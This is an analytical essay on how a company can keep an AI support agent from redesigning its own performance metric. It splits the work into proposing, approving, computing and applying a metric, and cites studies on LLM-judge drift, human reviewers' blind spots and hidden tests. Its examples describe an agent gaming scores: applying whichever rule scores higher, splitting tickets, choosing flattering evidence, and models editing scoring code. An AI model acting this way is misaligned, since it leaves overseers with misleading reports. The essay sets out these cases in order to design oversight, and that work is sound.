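A company can run all of these tests and still adopt a bad metric if the agent that proposed it also interprets the results. Changing a metric involves four powers: proposing a new rule, approving it, computing the scores, and applying them. Applying the scores means deciding what work the rule covers and what follows from each score. The table shows what the support agent could do with each power.

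| Power | What could go wrong if the support agent holds it |
|---|---|
| Propose | It suggests the 48-hour rule, which counts 240 failures as successes |
| Approve | It adopts the rule, and nobody asks which silent customers gave up |
| Compute | It files a customer's second message as a new ticket, so the first ticket counts as solved |
| Apply | It uses the 48-hour rule only where that rule gives the higher score |

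Proposing a metric does the least harm by itself, because somebody else can refuse it. The power to apply a metric is easier to overlook. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 tickets concern billing, and billing customers often write back to say thank you. The button counts 280 of those tickets as solved, and the 48-hour rule counts 260. For the other 600 tickets, the counts are 340 and 550. An agent that could choose a rule for each queue would report 280 + 550 = 830 solved tickets, compared with 620 using only the button and 810 using only the 48-hour rule. It could do this even if managers had approved both rules.

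An agent that computes a metric has direct access to the score. The US standards agency NIST noted in November 2025 that METR had seen models modify tests or scoring code during evaluations to raise their scores, often successfully. NIST treats this as cheating even if the model broke no explicit instruction, because the score no longer measures what the evaluator intended.

Scores can also change because a supplier updates the LLM judge. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment run in May 2026 and repeated in June, with the same named version of GPT-4o as evaluator. In May, all eight runs showed a strong coupling between the evaluator and the agent it judged, and in June none did. The paper infers that the supplier had updated the model without announcing it.

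Upgrading an AI judge can change the results a great deal, even when the upgrade is disclosed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine learning proposals. Switching to the newer version replaced 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. One new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. Replacing a judge therefore changes a company's metric, even if the rubric stays the same, so the replacement needs approval.

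### What a human approver can catch

People are better at spotting wrong numbers than wrong definitions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, along with figures supposedly produced by an AI system. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put errors in some of them. Participants caught 82% of typos such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding how the emissions were defined.

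A flawed KPI is usually calculated correctly but badly defined, so the 31% figure is the discouraging one for metric redesign. One hard table may account for much of that result, since the study used only ten tables. The participants were also online workers, not managers who knew the business.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. When participants had to correct each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones. A company that expects managers to propose a better metric before rejecting one will probably get more approvals. People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors, though this is only a correlation.

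### Criteria that change during grading

Managers may also approve a metric and later find that it isn't what they wanted, because people often work out their criteria while judging real cases. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine developers used a tool that suggests criteria for a language model's output and then writes code or prompts to check the output against them. The sample task was to extract the names of things mentioned in 100 tweets.

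Two participants first required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they noticed new kinds of mistakes. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

The change could reflect learning, since the first version of the rule may have been too strict, or it could reflect lower standards. The study can't distinguish the two. But the participants had looked only at outputs from the system they were grading, and several reinterpreted their criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior". A manager who refines a KPI by reading only the agent's tickets could adapt the KPI to the agent's habits in the same way. Reading some tickets handled by human staff as well would give the manager a comparison.

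Six of the nine developers began by asking the tool for criteria, so the study doesn't show what they would have chosen alone. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) compared aided and unaided choices by four policy experts, who listed the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two experts worked unaided and agreed on 27 topics. The other two started from 22 topics that GPT-4 had suggested, mostly merged or deleted them, and ended with 12. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five that GPT-4 had missed, such as civil society advocacy. With only four people, differences between the experts could explain much of the gap between 27 and 12.

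A larger experiment shows how an AI's suggestions can compromise human judgments meant to serve as an independent check on it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to label quotations from community discussions, mainly about COVID-19 and vaccination. They scored GPT-4's labels against the workers' majority choices using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and mistaken labels. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 against the choices of workers who had seen no suggestions, but the same labels scored 0.79 against the choices of workers who had reviewed GPT-4's suggestions.

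Some of that increase may be genuine, because unaided workers can overlook a label that fits, but nobody could tell how much from the assisted labels alone. The suggestions also changed the substance of the results. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in four quotations without suggestions and in 19 with them. At the support company, therefore, whoever phones customers to ask whether a problem was solved should not see the agent's verdict first.

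It may be safer for people to write their own criteria before they ask an AI system for criticism. *iRULER* (2026) takes a similar approach with a tool that helps users refine their criteria using a "rubric-of-rubrics". Letting a model rewrite the criteria is riskier. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a model added qualifiers and examples to criteria written by experts, which reduced agreement between automated and human grading by 15% to 20%. Short examples written by people improved agreement.

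### When the proposer also supplies the evidence

The managers in the support example depended on the agent for the proposal, the argument for it and the supporting figures. The agent's figure of 92% agreement was true, but it covered only confirmed cases.

Asking for examples would not have helped much. If the managers had asked for 20 tickets from silent customers and let the agent select them, it could easily have found 20 solved ones among the 570 available. It might have done so innocently, because a solved ticket makes a clearer example. All 20 tickets would then have passed, however carefully the managers checked them.

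If the managers instead draw 20 of the 810 silent customers at random and phone them, they should expect to find about six unsolved problems. The chance of finding none is 0.704²⁰, or less than 1 in 1,000. Both samples contain 20 tickets, so the difference comes entirely from who chooses them.

Before approvers read the agent's case for a metric, they can protect themselves by writing down what would make them reject it. They also need some evidence the agent did not select or produce. Otherwise they are mostly confirming that the agent's argument is consistent with the agent's own data.

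### Can a different model approve instead?

A second AI model could read every ticket, which no manager has time to do, but it may share the first model's biases. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on programming students' answers. Three researchers scored the feedback without knowing who had written it, and o1 scored it too. The researchers thought o1's feedback was good and scored it higher on average than that of seven of the nine assistants. But o1 rated its own feedback higher than the researchers did, and the assistants' feedback lower.

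The paper also says that using a different model as judge does not remove this bias, but it tested only o1. The claim comes from earlier work by Wataoka and co-authors, who found that models rate text higher when it is more predictable to them. Models with similar training data tend to find each other's text predictable, so a second model could favour the first one's work without recognizing it.

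Schroeder and colleagues have more direct evidence that models can agree for reasons people don't share. Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's, but against labels from unaided people, GPT-4 scored only 0.47 and Llama 0.44. Adding more model judges doesn't necessarily help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that chains of models evaluating each other can amplify a shared preference, such as fluency over accuracy, and that their agreement is not enough to validate a metric.

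The approving model's judgment can also depend on what it is shown. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests judges by showing them a randomly chosen failing score as if it came from an earlier evaluation, and concludes that such scores compromise their independence. A rubric can also make a judge less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, the survey of rubrics, cites a test by Shen and co-authors in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with a naively generated one.

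I would let a second model block a proposal but not approve one. A mistaken block takes people some time to review, while a mistaken approval leads the company to make decisions with a bad metric.

### Why hidden tests can improve incentives

Even a well-chosen metric covers only part of what a company wants, and an agent can neglect the rest. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), analyse whether random, hidden tests can reduce this problem. Their model is a game between an evaluator and a developer of AI models:

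1. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method for selecting test tasks.
2. The developer sees both and decides what kind of model to build.
3. The evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the score, which is the developer's payoff.

Society wants good average performance on all relevant tasks, weighted by importance, but neither the evaluator nor the developer necessarily knows all of them. If the evaluator announces a fixed list, the developer gains nothing from improving at anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best outcome when the evaluator is unaware of some tasks. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random and keeps it hidden until the model is finished, the developer does best by improving average performance across all the tasks it thinks might come up.

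Suppose a support agent needs four equally important skills, and its performance at each is the square root of the share of training devoted to it. If the developer knows the test covers only refunds and billing, it devotes half the training to each. Performance is 0.71 on those two skills and zero on the others, for an average of 0.35. If the developer thinks all four skills are equally likely to be tested, it devotes a quarter of the training to each, and the average rises to 0.50. The hidden test works even if the evaluator knows how to test only refunds and billing, as long as the developer doesn't know that.

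This works poorly in a closed loop, as does keeping a metric secret, so managers need a pool of tasks that the agent did not write.

Repeated testing also leaks information. After t rounds with k published tasks each, the developer has seen kt tasks. If there are N tasks in total, Truong and colleagues' upper bound on the resulting loss is proportional to

kt / (kt + N).

With N = 400 and four tasks per round, the fraction is 9% after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. With 32 tasks per round, it is 44% after 10 rounds. These figures describe how a worst-case limit grows, so they don't predict the actual loss. Using fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes each score noisier. If the tasks are similar, the random error in a four-task score is about 2.8 times that in a 32-task score.

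The evaluator can counter the leak by adding tasks to fill gaps in the pool, which user complaints or audits might reveal. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the loss from leakage kept growing when the pool never changed, but peaked and then declined when the evaluator corrected the pool. The simulated loss was small, under 0.01 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The public also can't easily audit hidden tests, a drawback the model doesn't include.

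### A procedure for changing a metric

A company can separate the four powers without much bureaucracy:

1. The agent or anyone else proposes a metric, states the underlying goal and explains what is wrong with the old metric.
2. An approver who does not gain from a higher score checks the proposal with independently chosen evidence.
3. The approver fixes the date of the change before anyone sees results from the period it will affect.
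4. Someone other than the agent computes both metrics on the same work, before and after that date.
5. The company publishes both sets of results and compares them with an outside anchor.
6. Managers apply the new metric only to the decisions named in the approval, and keep computing the old one for several more periods.

Suppose another support company adopts a new metric, and in its first quarter the new metric is 85 while the old one falls from 72 to 68. A chart that switches from the old metric to the new one would show a rise from 72 to 85. To find out what happened, the company applies the new metric to the previous quarter's tickets and phones 400 randomly chosen customers from each quarter.

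| Measure | Previous quarter | New quarter | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old metric | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| New metric | 88 | 85 | −3 |
| Customers who say the problem was solved | 71 | 64 | −7 |

The apparent gain of 13 points combines a 16-point jump from changing the rule (72 to 88) and a 3-point fall under the new rule (88 to 85). The phone survey also suggests a decline. If nothing had changed, a difference of 7 points or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The survey is too small to detect subtle changes, though. The company would need about 2,050 calls each quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 72% to 68%.

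If the new rule had instead given 80 for the previous quarter, the new metric would have risen by 5 points while the old one fell by 4, and readers could not have told from the two figures alone which was right. Given this survey result, the company should distrust the new metric. If the survey result had risen, the old metric would be more likely to be wrong.

Fixing the date of a metric change in advance matters because it is tempting to switch metrics in a quarter when results decline. The article in Issues in Science and Technology describes a similar safeguard in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI-enabled devices calls for a plan that specifies in advance what changes a system may undergo and how to validate them.

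A company can use the same overlap when it replaces an LLM judge. Zhang and Yang recommend having the old and new judges score a sample of known cases, which takes about 200 model calls. If the new judge is only stricter or more generous, the company can convert the old scores. If it ranks the cases differently, no conversion will work, and the company has to rescore the old work. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the company should not use it.

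Human standards can shift too, so an outside check based on human ratings needs some items that stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas twice, usually a few weeks apart, and included one unchanged idea both times. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. Between the two rounds, the team tuned an AI system to the first ratings. The system's apparent improvement disappeared after the team corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. A support company could likewise include some old conversations in every batch its staff review.

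### Stale metrics and lost expertise

One objection is that this caution leaves organizations stuck with bad metrics. A fixed KPI becomes less useful as products change and agents learn to raise it, and Truong and colleagues show that even a hidden test deteriorates if its pool never changes. A company that took a year to replace the 48-hour rule might do more harm than one that replaced it hastily.

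Organizations should revise metrics on a schedule and give the job to someone whose own score doesn't depend on the result. This may rule out the support manager, whose bonus could rise with the agent's KPI. The article in Issues in Science and Technology recommends periodic independent reviews and several evaluators with different incentives. It also lists warning signs, such as scores that suddenly approach the maximum or rise while real outcomes don't improve.

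Some failures can't wait for the next review, so I think a company should let many people suspend a metric but very few replace it. If staff discover that the agent has been hiding the link to human help, managers can stop using the KPI that day and rely on phone calls until the reviewer approves a replacement. This removes the bad incentive without letting anyone use the emergency as an excuse to choose a flattering metric.

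An outside reviewer knows less about the tickets than the agent or the support manager, and may reject a good metric after misunderstanding it. Quarterly reviews would delay a good proposal by about six weeks on average, if proposals arrive at random times. The company also has to pay for the phone calls and for computing two metrics.

Most of this expertise is useful for proposing metrics, which the agent can still do. Eight of the nine developers in Shankar and colleagues' study were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. The agent can also answer the reviewer's questions and point out mistakes in a rejection, as long as it doesn't make the decision.

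An agent can invent any number of diagnostic measures to find its own mistakes without going through the full procedure, since waiting for approval would only slow it down. The company needs the procedure when it starts using one of those measures to train the agent, choose between versions or decide whether to keep using the agent.
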